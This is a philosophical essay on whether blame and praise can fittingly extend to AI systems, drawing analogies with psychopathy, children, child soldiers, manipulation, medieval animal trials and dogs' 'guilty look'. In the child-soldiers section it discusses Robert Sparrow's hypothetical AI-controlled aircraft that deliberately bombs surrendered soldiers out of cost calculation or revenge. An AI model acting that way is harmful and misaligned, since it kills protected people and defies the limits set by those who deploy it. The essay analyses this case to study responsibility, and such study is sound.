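# Extending blame and praise to new kinds of agents: what the cases of animals, institutions and unusual human minds show about AI

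## Blame, praise and argument by analogy

To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as open to blame or praise for what they do. People do this by resenting and thanking one another, asking for reasons, expecting apologies, forgiving, punishing and rewarding. They usually direct these responsibility practices at ordinary adults, but have also applied them more widely. Courts have tried animals, the public holds companies to account, and parents scold children they don't yet consider fully responsible. Philosophers still disagree about how much blame is appropriate for a person with psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of empathy and remorse.

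AI systems raise a similar question because they carry out tasks without a person directing each step, and some of what they do causes harm. Some philosophers think we can extend blame and praise to these systems, since we have already extended them so widely. Others reply that people can blame anything, but blaming something does not make it blameworthy. To judge between them, we need to know what people respond to when they blame, and when a similarity between two cases supports a conclusion.

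### Strawson on resentment

Most current work on blame starts from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture in which the British philosopher tried to reconcile two sides of an old dispute about free will. One side held that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true (roughly, if earlier causes fix everything that happens). The other held that blame is justified anyway, because it usefully regulates behaviour. Strawson thought that both overlooked what it is like to deal with other people.

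If a stranger treads on your foot, it may hurt just as much whether she stumbled or stamped, but you will probably resent her only if she stamped, or saw your foot and didn't care. (Strawson's own example is a hand, and Michelle Mason's *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) uses a toe on a crowded bus.) Your resentment responds to the regard, disregard or malice that her act expressed, which philosophers now call her quality of will. Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes. They include gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings, indignation on behalf of others and guilt about one's own conduct. He argued that they all rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

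Now suppose the stranger says that the bus lurched, or that she hadn't seen your foot. This is an excuse. It clears her of one act, and she remains someone you could resent tomorrow. It would be quite different to learn that she was in the grip of a delusion, or that the foot on yours belonged to a three-year-old. This is an exemption, which, as Paul Russell explains, makes the agent an inappropriate target of reactive attitudes more generally and not just on this occasion. (Strawson described both kinds of plea, but the labels came later.)

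When people exempt someone, they tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing that person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that you can fight or negotiate with someone you view this way, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. We can also view ordinary adults this way, for instance to rest from the strains of involvement, though he doubted that anyone could keep it up for long.

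He admitted that the contrast was crude. Parents of young children cannot take either attitude purely, so they compromise between the two in a way that shifts as the child grows. The account therefore already allows for borderline cases, which matters for any agent that has only some of an ordinary adult's capacities.

Strawson wrote only about human beings, but two more of his points bear on machines. He argued that we exempt people because they are incapable, in some respect, of ordinary relationships, and never merely because something caused their behaviour, since that may be true of all behaviour. If he is right, a machine isn't exempt merely because it was running its program, and anyone who wants to exempt it has to say what it is incapable of. He also held that the framework of reactive attitudes as a whole comes with human society and needs no outside justification, but that we can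 always criticise and modify particular practices within it. Extending blame to a new kind of agent looks like such a modification, so it needs reasons.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Philosophers disagree about whether being responsible explains holding responsible, or the reverse. On the property view, an agent is responsible because of facts about it, such as its control over its actions and its grasp of their consequences, and blame is correct when it fits those facts. On the process view, our attitudes and practices of holding agents responsible explain what it is to be responsible. Many people read Strawson as a process theorist, but Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), caution that he never explicitly reversed the order of explanation and that scholars contest this reading.

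Oimann and Tollon use young children to illustrate an obvious objection to the process view. If most people began to hold toddlers morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that toddlers had become responsible. A property theorist can answer that toddlers lack the necessary capacities. A process theorist cannot treat capacities as the foundation, so the usual repair is to require that the attitude be fitting, meaning that there is a reason of the right kind to feel it toward its object. For example, someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake may be rational to feel afraid, but the fear is not fitting. Likewise, blame is fitting when its target is blameworthy, whether or not blaming does any good. I think this repair is a problem for anyone who hoped to settle the matter by observing practice, because a process theorist who accepts it can no longer infer that AI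 systems are responsible just from the fact that people blame them.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility:

- Attributability: an act expresses the agent's character.
- Answerability: others can ask the agent for its reasons.
- Accountability: others can properly resent or sanction the agent.

An argument that establishes one of these for a machine may not establish the other two. A program that could give its real reasons for refusing a loan might be answerable in some minimal sense without giving the applicant anything to resent.

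### The argument from adaptability

Much of the interest in blaming machines comes from a worry about responsibility gaps, cases where a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions of responsibility for it. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that such cases are increasing because nobody has enough control over what some machines do.

The conditions he had in mind are familiar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that a person contributed causally to the outcome, could consider the likely consequences, and acted freely. A responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible, is easy to confuse with the problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is spread across many people. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed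 six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, but many of those involved could have acted differently, so they shared responsibility.

Whether gaps exist depends partly on one's view of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found none who combined the process view with a belief in gaps. This is unsurprising, because if control makes people responsible, losing it can leave nobody responsible, but if practices come first, people can adjust them. Property theorists can also argue against gaps. Johannes Himmelreich, one of the seven, argues that a commander who cannot control the harm an autonomous weapon does may still control the risk of that harm, and is therefore responsible.

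Another response is to hold the machine itself responsible, and Daniel Tigard, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), defends a version of this. The general argument, which we can call the argument from adaptability, has three steps:

1. People have extended blame and praise to agents unlike ordinary adults.
2. AI systems resemble those agents.
3. So people can extend blame and praise to AI systems.

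Step 1 is a historical claim and hard to deny. Step 2 is more doubtful because any two things resemble each other in some way, and step 3 is unclear because "can" might mean several things.

### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a new one, the target. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns, so that one can see where the cases are alike, where they differ and where nobody knows. (The technical terms, positive, negative and neutral analogy, go back to Keynes.) Here is how the trodden foot might look next to an imaginary delivery robot:

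| | Source: a passenger treads on your foot | Target: a delivery robot rolls over it |
|---|---|---|
| Likenesses | She hurt you, was heading somewhere, and could have gone round | It hurt you, was heading somewhere, and could have gone round |
| Unlikenesses | She has money of her own and can pay you | It owns nothing |
| Unknowns | Her act can express disregard for you | Can its act do so? |
| Conclusion | Resenting her can be fitting | Can resenting it be fitting? |

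An argument by analogy needs likenesses that are relevant to its conclusion, so counting them is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with two relations that have the same logical properties: "has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that line segments of the same length do too, because the logical likeness has nothing to do with why swans gather.

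Hesse therefore set stricter requirements. The two cases must have observable likenesses, those likenesses must be causally linked in the source to the feature being carried over, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. The encyclopedia entry treats the last two requirements as on the right track but too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and conjectured that metal points would attract lightning as they did the fluid. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth.

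Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the idea behind these requirements but loosens them. It requires a clear connection in the source case, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the feature being inferred in the target. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and that no critical difference between the two cases prevents it.

English law shows how this works in practice. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness might hurt someone, and she had no chance to inspect the contents before drinking. Courts later extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to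 examine the crane and knew about the defects. The courts treated the lift like the bottle rather than like the crane, which it resembles more, because they were asking whether the feature that had justified liability was still present.

The argument from adaptability must also rest on a shared feature that made blame apt in the source case. If Strawson is right about the passenger, your resentment was apt because of her disregard for you. The robot's likenesses to her then give little reason by themselves to blame it, and whether blame is apt depends on the features in the row of unknowns. A process theorist may instead say that blame is apt for the passenger because she takes part in a practice of demand and reply. We should then ask whether the robot can take part in it. The two views therefore disagree about which likenesses count.

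Many arguments by analogy are meant only to show that an idea deserves further investigation. In the 1930s the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl in a way previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy only had to justify the tests. I can't think of any comparable test that would show whether resentment toward a robot is fitting, so an analogy about blame has to provide more of the support for its conclusion.

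### Four conclusions to keep apart

What counts as a critical difference also depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. That the robot owns nothing matters a great deal if the question is who should pay your doctor, and hardly at all if the question is whether it showed you disregard. The "can" in the argument from adaptability might express any of these conclusions:

- People will blame the new agent.
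- Blaming it has a point, because it does something valuable.
- Blaming it is fitting.
- Morality or law should hold it responsible.

People seem willing to blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment in which participants blamed a human, a group agent and an AI-driven robot to a relatively similar degree. Oimann and Tollon think such findings matter most for process theorists, who have to consider seriously whether we should blame robots. But how often people blame something is weak evidence that it deserves blame, because people's reactions can go wrong on a large scale. *Who is responsible?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Kate Manne's point that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power and keep vulnerable groups in line.

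In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges argue that blaming AI can serve many of the functions that blaming humans serves. They conclude that we have a pro tanto reason to extend blame to AI, meaning a real reason that other reasons might outweigh. This argument concerns what blame achieves, and different premises are needed to show that blaming AI could be fitting. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte make that case separately, arguing that the behaviour of AI systems can manifest quality of will. Strawson's view supports keeping the two questions separate, since he thought that defending blame by its social usefulness alone leaves out something vital.

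*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountability exists to maintain or improve society, and that only humans should be held to account for this purpose. It also warns that mistakenly treating a machine as a moral agent can hide a responsibility gap. Altehenger and Menges also reason from the good that a practice does, but they favour extending blame to machines. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since one can think it useful to blame a machine and still want a human to answer for the harm.

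In the case of the delivery robot, each conclusion about blame gives little support to the next. If a survey found that nine in ten pedestrians blame the robot, their blame might still do no good, because the robot may have no way of registering it. If the robot did register blame, and slowed down near feet once enough people had shouted, blaming it would be useful. But thumping a jammed vending machine can be useful too, and nobody thinks the machine deserves it. On Strawson's account, blame is fitting only if the robot showed disregard for you when it rolled over your foot. Even if it did, a court might sensibly make the delivery company pay, since the company has money and chose to put the robot on the pavement. The company might have to pay even if everyone there had taken every reasonable care, in which case nobody need deserve your resentment.

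## Psychopathy, childhood and manipulation

The delivery robot and the passenger differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter to blame. Some human cases are more useful because the people in them differ from an ordinary adult in fewer ways. A person with psychopathy can plan and argue but has little empathy. A child has feelings and wishes but doesn't yet grasp much of morality. A victim of manipulation may have all of an adult's abilities and still act on goals that someone else planted. People adjust blame in each case, and philosophers have used some of these adjustments to argue about machines.

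### Psychopathy

David Shoemaker uses his three kinds of responsibility to explain why people feel torn about such cases. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) he discusses "marginal" agents, including people with depression, dementia, autism and psychopathy, who seem open to some kinds of blame and praise but not to others. According to Matthew Talbert's review of the book (2016), Shoemaker thinks we care about one another's character, judgment and regard, and respond to each with different feelings. An agent can therefore be responsible in one way and not in another. The last column gives the verdict on psychopathy, as Ben Abelson summarises it in another review.

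| Kind of responsibility | What people assess | Typical feelings | Does it survive in psychopathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character: what someone cares about and is committed to | Admiration, disdain | Fully |
| Answerability | Judgment: how someone weighs one option against another | Pride, regret | To some degree |
| Accountability | Regard: how someone takes other people into account | Gratitude, anger | No |

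Suppose a man with psychopathy cheats an elderly neighbour out of her savings and laughs about it. Disdain for him is fitting because the act expresses what he cares about, even though he can barely recognise the force of moral considerations. Answerability requires more. We can ask him why he cheated her instead of leaving her alone, but he can compare the two options properly only if he can see her interests as a reason not to cheat her, and he has serious trouble doing that. If she is angry with him, she is also demanding that he take up her point of view and appreciate what he did to her. Shoemaker thinks that this kind of anger makes sense only toward someone who can understand the demand and meet it, and the man may be able to do no more than notice that she is angry.

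Some experimental evidence suggests that people with psychopathy do not appreciate moral wrongs in the usual way. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes tests that he and his collaborators ran on prisoners. They used words such as "murder" to see whether thoughts of wrongdoing set off a negative reaction in under a second, too fast to fake easily. Prisoners who scored low on psychopathy had this reaction. In those who scored high, it was weak or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that people with psychopathy can state moral rules without appreciating them, and that the law should confine and treat them instead of punishing them. The tests support the claim that a certain automatic reaction is missing. The claim that appreciating a wrong requires this reaction is a further, philosophical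 one.

Talbert accepts much of this but doubts that anger always aims at a reply. We can be angry with a torturer who is deeply committed to his work, or with someone who has died, without expecting either to acknowledge anything. Shoemaker could answer that the torturer still has a dormant capacity for empathy, and that the dead person had that capacity while alive. But Talbert thinks there may be a kind of anger that responds simply to another intelligent being's unjustifiable cruelty, and he counts it as moral blame. Others object to dividing responsibility into kinds. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the philosopher Gary Watson held that we blame the psychopath for his cruelty without holding him accountable, and his critics replied that attributability is all that responsibility requires. Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012)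 defends a single, unified kind of responsibility against Shoemaker's three.

An AI system that plans, argues and does harm without empathy might also be attributable but not accountable, though it may lack much more than the man who cheated his neighbour. He enjoys things, wants things and has a life in which his cruelty forms a pattern. Disdain responds to this pattern, which Abelson calls a "deep self" made up of cares and commitments. Talbert notes that animals and very young children may not have a character in this sense. A machine with stable goals might have something like commitments without feeling anything, in which case it could still be attributable. But if caring requires feeling, there may be less in the machine to disdain. The anger Talbert describes is even harder to extend to machines, since a machine that is merely indifferent to pain isn't obviously cruel.

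Psychopathy also doesn't settle whether a machine without feelings could be accountable. Shoemaker describes empathy as either coming to see other people's concerns as reasons or coming to feel what they feel. Psychopathy impairs both, so we can't learn from it which one accountability needs. A machine might have only the first, giving real weight to your interests while feeling nothing. Shoemaker's discussion of autism suggests that this wouldn't be enough. He thinks difficulty in feeling empathy can keep some autistic people from being accountable even though they can judge reasons well.

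### Children

Shoemaker asks whether someone can meet the demand expressed in anger. Victoria McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, thinks that making this demand can help create the ability to meet it. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible if they have the capacity to respond to moral reasons. They often model this capacity on fragility. A glass is fragile if its structure would make it shatter in a suitable range of conditions, but it can still survive a fall by chance. McGeer asks why a person with the capacity to respond to reasons would deserve blame if she failed to do so by a similar chance.

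McGeer answers that responding to moral reasons is a skill, more like speaking a language than like being fragile. Skills come in degrees, improve with practice and get rusty without it. We also have to learn a language from other people's reactions, and she thinks the same is true of morality, since people work out together how they should treat one another. Blame is one of these reactions. In blaming a wrongdoer, we ask her to explain herself and, if she can't, to admit the fault and do better. When this goes well, she becomes more responsive to reasons. McGeer calls blame "proleptic" because it helps to create the capacity it presupposes. On her view, an agent can be responsible without already having the full skill, as long as it is susceptible to this kind of influence and experiences it as moral address. She suspects that human emotional sensitivities play a large part in this.

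McGeer writes about agents in general, but Daphne Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, shows how the idea might work for a child. A four-year-old on a train gets so excited that he starts screaming about everything he sees. His father, annoyed, tells him to look around at the people he is bothering. The boy looks, and for the next fifteen minutes he whispers. He couldn't have worked out for himself that the other passengers' comfort was a reason to be quiet. But because he minded that his father was angry and had the beginnings of concern for others (even infants tend to soothe someone in pain), the reproach could draw his attention to that reason and help to move him by it. Brandenburg thinks the father's reproach was sincere and appropriate, but she doesn't think the boy deserved blame, because blame would have attributed to him a disregard for others that he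 wasn't yet capable of.

In *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children* (2021), Brandenburg objects that McGeer's view makes children responsible in the same way as adults, only less so. With adults, blame can also reveal a disagreement. For example, a friend might have hidden from you that he once dated your partner. When you confront him, he may see that he was wrong, or he may insist that it was a kind white lie. You can then avoid him, or stay friends and accept that he sees these things differently. A small child who hits another child can't defend a considered view about hitting and live with the social consequences. So even if a machine learned from reproach as a small child does, it would have only a child's kind of responsibility.

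Would it have earned even that? A child grows up, and this seems to be much of the point of reproaching him. Yet Brandenburg's other main example suggests that reproach can work without growth. In a documentary by Louis Theroux, a man named Earl, who has severe brain damage, comes in after losing a video game and verbally abuses his mother. Theroux suggests that he apologise. Earl says that she doesn't care, then looks at her, sees that she is crying and hugs her. He will probably never learn to notice such things unaided, but on Brandenburg's reading the reproach helped him to notice this one. (She admits that he may only have wanted Theroux to like him.)

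Feeling is harder to do without. The boy and Earl respond to reproach because other people's anger and distress affect them. McGeer leaves open exactly which emotions are necessary, so her view doesn't rule out a machine that takes rebukes as moral address without feeling anything. Still, a change in behaviour isn't enough. Whether AI systems learn from blame is an empirical matter, but a system could learn to avoid whatever people complain about without treating the complaint as a reason, much as a spam filter adjusts when you mark a message as junk. Blaming such a system might serve a purpose, but McGeer's argument that people deserve blame wouldn't apply to it, because she argues that we respect people as persons by giving them the feedback they need, and we don't owe a spam filter that kind of respect.

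### Child soldiers

The father on the train can take charge of his son and apologise to the other passengers, but it is much less clear who should answer for what a child soldier does. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses child soldiers to explain his worry about autonomous weapons.

He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for the destruction of other robots. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

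- The programmers may have warned of the danger, and if the weapon learns from experience they can neither predict nor control all its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepts the risk of stray shells when ordering artillery fire, but a shell doesn't choose its own target, and this weapon does.
- The machine can't suffer in the way that Sparrow thinks punishment requires.

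Sparrow argues that child soldiers leave a similar gap in responsibility. They make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to bear responsibility for it. The gap remains even when they are reliable, and a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks there are cases, without sharp boundaries, between things too simple to act for themselves and agents who can answer for what they do. People usually deal with these cases by pretending that each belongs to one group or the other. He expects autonomous weapons to remain among them for the foreseeable future. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

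The weakest step is the claim that nobody is responsible for the people child soldiers kill. A commander who gives a ten-year-old a rifle may not control where the child points it, but he controls whether the child has one. Blaming him for the resulting deaths doesn't seem unfair, and Himmelreich relies on the same kind of control over risk in the case of autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could also close the gap by agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. Sparrow would reply that this means punishing people for things they couldn't control. That is a good objection to treating an officer as if he had ordered a massacre, but a much weaker objection to blaming him for deploying a weapon that might commit one.

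The comparison is also persuasive partly because the commander harms the children. They can be frightened and hurt, and he takes away their childhood and perhaps their adult lives. None of this applies to a weapon without feelings or a future of its own. But Sparrow doesn't need the weapon to be harmed in this way to show that it isn't responsible, because an agent that can't understand the wrong it does is a poor candidate for accountability whether or not it will later mature.

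Sparrow's claim about the officer depends on the assumption that the agent acts for itself, which is easy to grant for a child. He admits that children are far more autonomous than any robot of his day, and he leaves open how autonomous machines could become. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls a robot strongly autonomous if it acts for reasons internal to it and in light of its own experience. Many people would deny that weapons act in this sense. *Robots and respect*, a later paper by Sparrow, acknowledges that the strongest version of one argument against autonomous weapons works only if the robot itself does the killing. A robot that is merely the means by which an officer kills is closer to artillery than to a child.

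### Manipulation

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Simon Courtenage (2023) accepts that machines make choices but argues that they aren't responsible for them because the goals behind those choices come from their designers. He compares machines to people who have been secretly manipulated.

Suppose a schemer wants Ann to harm Bob. He might quietly block every option that would leave Bob unharmed, so that Ann can choose only how to harm him. Courtenage thinks Ann may still be responsible, because she may be doing what she wants. But if the schemer tampers with Ann's beliefs and desires until she can't conceive of doing anything else, she isn't responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control", in which the victims do what they want but someone else has arranged what they want.

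Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. Engineers who build a system to sort faces into those that may be lying and those that may not have also settled what it will try to do. It can't add a category for faces it likes, or stop because it disagrees with the method. Adding some randomness wouldn't free it, because the designers would have chosen that too. Even if it could rewrite its own code, it would judge the changes by standards that came from the original design. (He thinks that companies escape this problem because their human members bring wills of their own.)

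One objection is that upbringing shapes people's goals too. A woman who rejects her parents' religion may do so with habits of judgment she learned from them. If she can't be responsible until she escapes everyone else's influence, nobody is responsible for anything. Courtenage gives an answer while discussing a different objection. He cites the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that people can be free enough as long as the influence of others stays below some threshold. Parents do compete for influence with friends, books and experience, and they rarely get exactly the child they planned. But if this is the difference between people and machines, a machine is excused because its designers control it so tightly, and merely having a designer doesn't excuse it.

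Shoemaker would resist even this. Abelson reports that, for Shoemaker, a person's history is evidence of what she is like now but doesn't itself determine whether she is responsible. On that view, a manipulated person who now has real contempt for others can be responsible for acting on it, and a machine's origins wouldn't themselves determine whether it is responsible either.

The comparison also leaves out a difference between Ann and the machine. Ann had values of her own before the schemer interfered, and the fact that he overrode them is a large part of why we see her as a victim. A machine that has had its goals from the start has no earlier self to override. Courtenage could say instead that the machine never had a will of its own. That might be true, but then the machine would be exempt because it lacks something that responsible agents have, and the argument would no longer depend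 on the comparison with manipulation.

When we learn that someone manipulated Ann, we blame that person for Bob's injuries. If the comparison did hold, tight control by designers would also give us a reason to blame them, at least for harms they intended or should have foreseen. This is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's argument, in which the programmers escape blame because the weapon has become too independent of them. One machine could fit both descriptions only if its designers had fixed its goals but couldn't foresee how it would pursue them, and then they might still be to blame for taking the risk.

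Courtenage concedes that a loosely designed robot might be free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say where the threshold lies. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the happy people it meets. The concession matters more for general-purpose AI systems than for his face sorter, since developers train such systems on huge amounts of material and can't list in advance everything the systems will do. But giving designers less control doesn't automatically give the machine more, as his own point about randomness shows. A loose design also wouldn't supply the concern for others that Shoemaker thinks accountability requires. For example, a robot that had learned from cheerful people how to cheer others up might still see nothing wrong with telling jokes to a man at his wife's funeral.

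## Animals on trial and dogs at home

Children and people with psychopathy belong to the same species as the people who judge them, but from the thirteenth century onwards, courts in France and neighbouring countries also tried animals for killing people and had many of them hanged. These trials seem to be a strong precedent for blaming machines, provided the courts really blamed the animals.

### The sow of Falaise

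On 9 January 1386 the hangman of Falaise, in Normandy, acknowledged receiving ten sous and ten deniers for dragging a three-year-old sow to the place of execution and hanging her, and another ten sous for a new glove. The sow was hanged because she had eaten the face of a baby in his crib, and the baby had died. According to Executed Today (2013), a blog about the history of executions, this receipt is the only primary source for the case.

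Later writers added most of the story now told about the sow. E. P. Evans, whose *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906) introduced English readers to the subject, wrote that the court had her maimed in the head and forelegs to match the child's injuries, and that she was dressed in a man's clothes for the gallows. He also described a church fresco of the scene, since whitewashed over. Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Homicidal Hogs* points out that the picture of the fresco in his book is a reconstruction from written descriptions. Carson (1917), in *The Trial of Animals and Insects*, added a crowd that included noblemen in armour and falconers with their hawks. The historian Paul Friedland, whose research Executed Today reports, thinks writers made up such details because the sight of a pig on a gallows baffled them.

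The practice was real. Clerks in Burgundy and Normandy recorded many similar payments in their account books, among ordinary expenses and without comment. In 1349 a pig spent 146 days in the prison at Pont-de-l'Arche, at the same daily rate as a human prisoner. In 1386 an executioner travelled almost eighty kilometres to hang another pig. The records often call the animal's act "murder", which in French law then implied premeditation or stealth. The historian Peter Dinzelbacher, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Insects and animals felt the weight of medieval law*, has no doubt that the trials were "absolutely serious", although no surviving law mentions putting an animal before a judge.

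Secular courts tried individual animals, usually pigs, which they could lock up and kill. They couldn't do this with a swarm of locusts, so farmers with an infestation turned to the church courts, which tried the whole species. Leeson (2013) describes the procedure in *Vermin Trials*. An official put the community's complaint to the court, which appointed a lawyer for the vermin and summoned them up to three times. If the court convicted them, it ordered them to leave or face excommunication and anathema, a formal curse. Locusts in Lombardy got six days' notice in 1541. In Mainz, the judges excused some flies for failing to appear because the flies were small and not yet of age.

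### Why try a pig?

The courts may have believed that animals could commit crimes against people, which is how *The Law is an Ass* (Beirnes, 1994) explains the prosecutions. Some judgments fit this view well. In 1457 a court at Savigny condemned a sow for killing a five-year-old boy but spared her six piglets, because although they had blood on them, nobody could prove that they had helped. In 1750 a French court sentenced a man for bestiality but acquitted the donkey, finding that she was a victim of violence and hadn't acted of her own free will. The local priest had testified that he had known her for four years and that she had always been virtuous (*Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, The Public Domain Review).

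The donkey's acquittal looks like what Strawson would call an excuse. It only makes sense to excuse an agent you might otherwise have blamed, so if the court meant what it said, it had extended blame to donkeys, along with some of the protections that go with it. It would have done so because of a belief about what donkeys understand, and if that belief was false, the blame was never fitting, however careful the court was.

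Other explanations don't require anyone to have thought the animals wicked. Evans argued that people feared an unpunished killing would let demons take hold of the place where it happened, so the execution would have been a kind of cleansing. A less supernatural explanation is that the law helped a community restore order after something horrifying, because treating the death as a murder gave people a procedure to follow. In 1317 a horse killed a man near Paris and its owner hid it from the judges. They fined him and had a figure of a horse hanged instead, though nobody can have thought the figure deserved it.

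The authorities may also have wanted to reassure grieving parents and frightened neighbours by showing that they took the death seriously. That would give the execution a purpose whether or not the pig was to blame. It is harder to see how the execution could have served the usual aims of punishment. London Review of Books' *Animal Trials* observes that execution can't rehabilitate a pig and is unlikely to have had much effect on the rest of the herd. Friedland thinks that modern readers look for deterrence because they need to believe it is the main purpose of punishment. But some medieval judges did mention deterrence. A court that condemned a pig near Laon in 1494 acted "in detestation and horror of the said crime", and also to make an example. The example may have been meant for other pigs or for their owners, but the court's horror sounds much like indignation.

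Leeson offers an economic explanation of the vermin trials. The Church lived largely on tithes, typically about a tenth of the harvest, and farmers evaded them by hiding produce or planting crops that the Church taxed at a lower rate. Tithe collectors could rarely prove evasion, so the Church relied on the threat of excommunication, which worked only if people believed in it. Insects and rodents eventually move on or die anyway. If they did so soon after a court had cursed them, the curse seemed to have worked, and farmers had more reason to fear it themselves. Judges had to decide how long to let a trial run, because a quick departure was more impressive but a longer trial gave the pests more time to go.

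On this account, the Church could formally blame weevils without any judge holding them responsible. Leeson limits his argument to church trials of vermin, so it doesn't explain the trials of pigs. The evidence doesn't show whether those trials were about guilt, order or reassurance, and different people at the same hanging may have had different reasons for being there. Courts certainly extended procedure and punishment to pigs, but they couldn't extend the rest of our responsibility practices, because a pig can't give its reasons, apologise or accept forgiveness.

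### Retribution against sharks

In *Judging the Goring Ox*, Goodwin and Benforado (2014) used animal attacks similar to the Falaise case to find out whether people today want retribution, meaning punishment because an offender deserves it. This is hard to establish with human offenders, because a serious crime gives us reason to want both retribution and deterrence. When the researchers asked 121 people how much the severity of the harm should matter for each purpose, the average ratings were almost identical (4.43 and 4.46 out of 5).

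Killing one shark doesn't deter others, because sharks don't learn about each other's punishment. When a separate group of 204 people were asked whether it would, their average answer was only 1.46 on a nine-point scale. That leaves two motives for killing a shark, retribution and stopping that particular animal from attacking again. The researchers separated these motives by changing details that shouldn't affect how dangerous the animal is.

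| Participants | What differed | What people judged | Average on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 students | Authorities killed the shark that had attacked, or a nearly identical one | How much the shark deserved to die | 3.64 for the attacker, 1.70 for the other |
| 407 people online | Authorities caught the shark that had attacked, or a nearly identical one | How painful its death should be | 2.75 for the attacker, 1.74 for the other |
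| 500 people online | The shark had killed a ten-year-old girl, or a man who had sexually abused children | How painful its death should be | 2.89 for the girl's killer, 2.08 for the man's |

In the second and third experiments the shark was going to die in any case, so making its death more painful couldn't protect anyone. Statistical tests also linked the differences to people's wish to avenge the victim or make amends, and not to how dangerous they thought the shark was. (The paper also cites the matching injuries at Falaise as evidence of retribution, but the hangman's receipt doesn't mention them.)

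The averages were low, and most participants didn't express a strong desire for vengeance. Goodwin and Benforado conclude that retributive feeling toward animals is fairly widespread but possibly weak, and probably implicit. They suspect that people see some low-level purpose in an animal's attack, but didn't test this.

The third experiment gives reason to doubt that such reactions show what deserves blame. The shark didn't know whether it was biting a schoolgirl or a child abuser, so its attitude to its victim, if it had one, was the same in both cases. People were responding to how much they minded the death. An earlier experiment with 253 people found the same pattern for a bull, a pit bull, a shark and a human bomber. Support for killing the attacker rose as the loss went from damaged property to a dog, a homeless man and a young girl. If people want to punish a robot more when it kills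 a child, that won't show that they have noticed any disregard in the robot.

### The guilty look

People who live with dogs scold them, praise them and make up with them afterwards, which goes further than wanting to punish them. Many are sure, from a dog's guilty look, that it knows when it has done wrong. If they are right, at least one kind of animal responds to blame with something like remorse.

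Alexandra Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested this by filming 14 dogs over a series of trials. In each trial, the owner told the dog not to take a piece of food and then left. Either the dog ate the food or the experimenter removed it, and the owner then returned and either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. Dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the food, and scolding had a stronger effect when they had not. Horowitz concluded that the look is best understood as a response to the owner, not as a sign that the dog understands it has done wrong.

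Many owners would object that their dog looks guilty before they have discovered what it did. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action ...?*, therefore repeated the test in Croatia with 96 dogs and no scolding. Again, half the dogs ate the forbidden food and the experimenter took it away from the other half. The researchers also varied whether food was in plain view when the owner returned, in case dogs react to evidence of a misdeed rather than to having committed it. Owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking, then guessed whether they had eaten the food. They guessed that the dog had eaten it in 26 of the 48 cases where it had and in 26 of the 48 where it hadn't.

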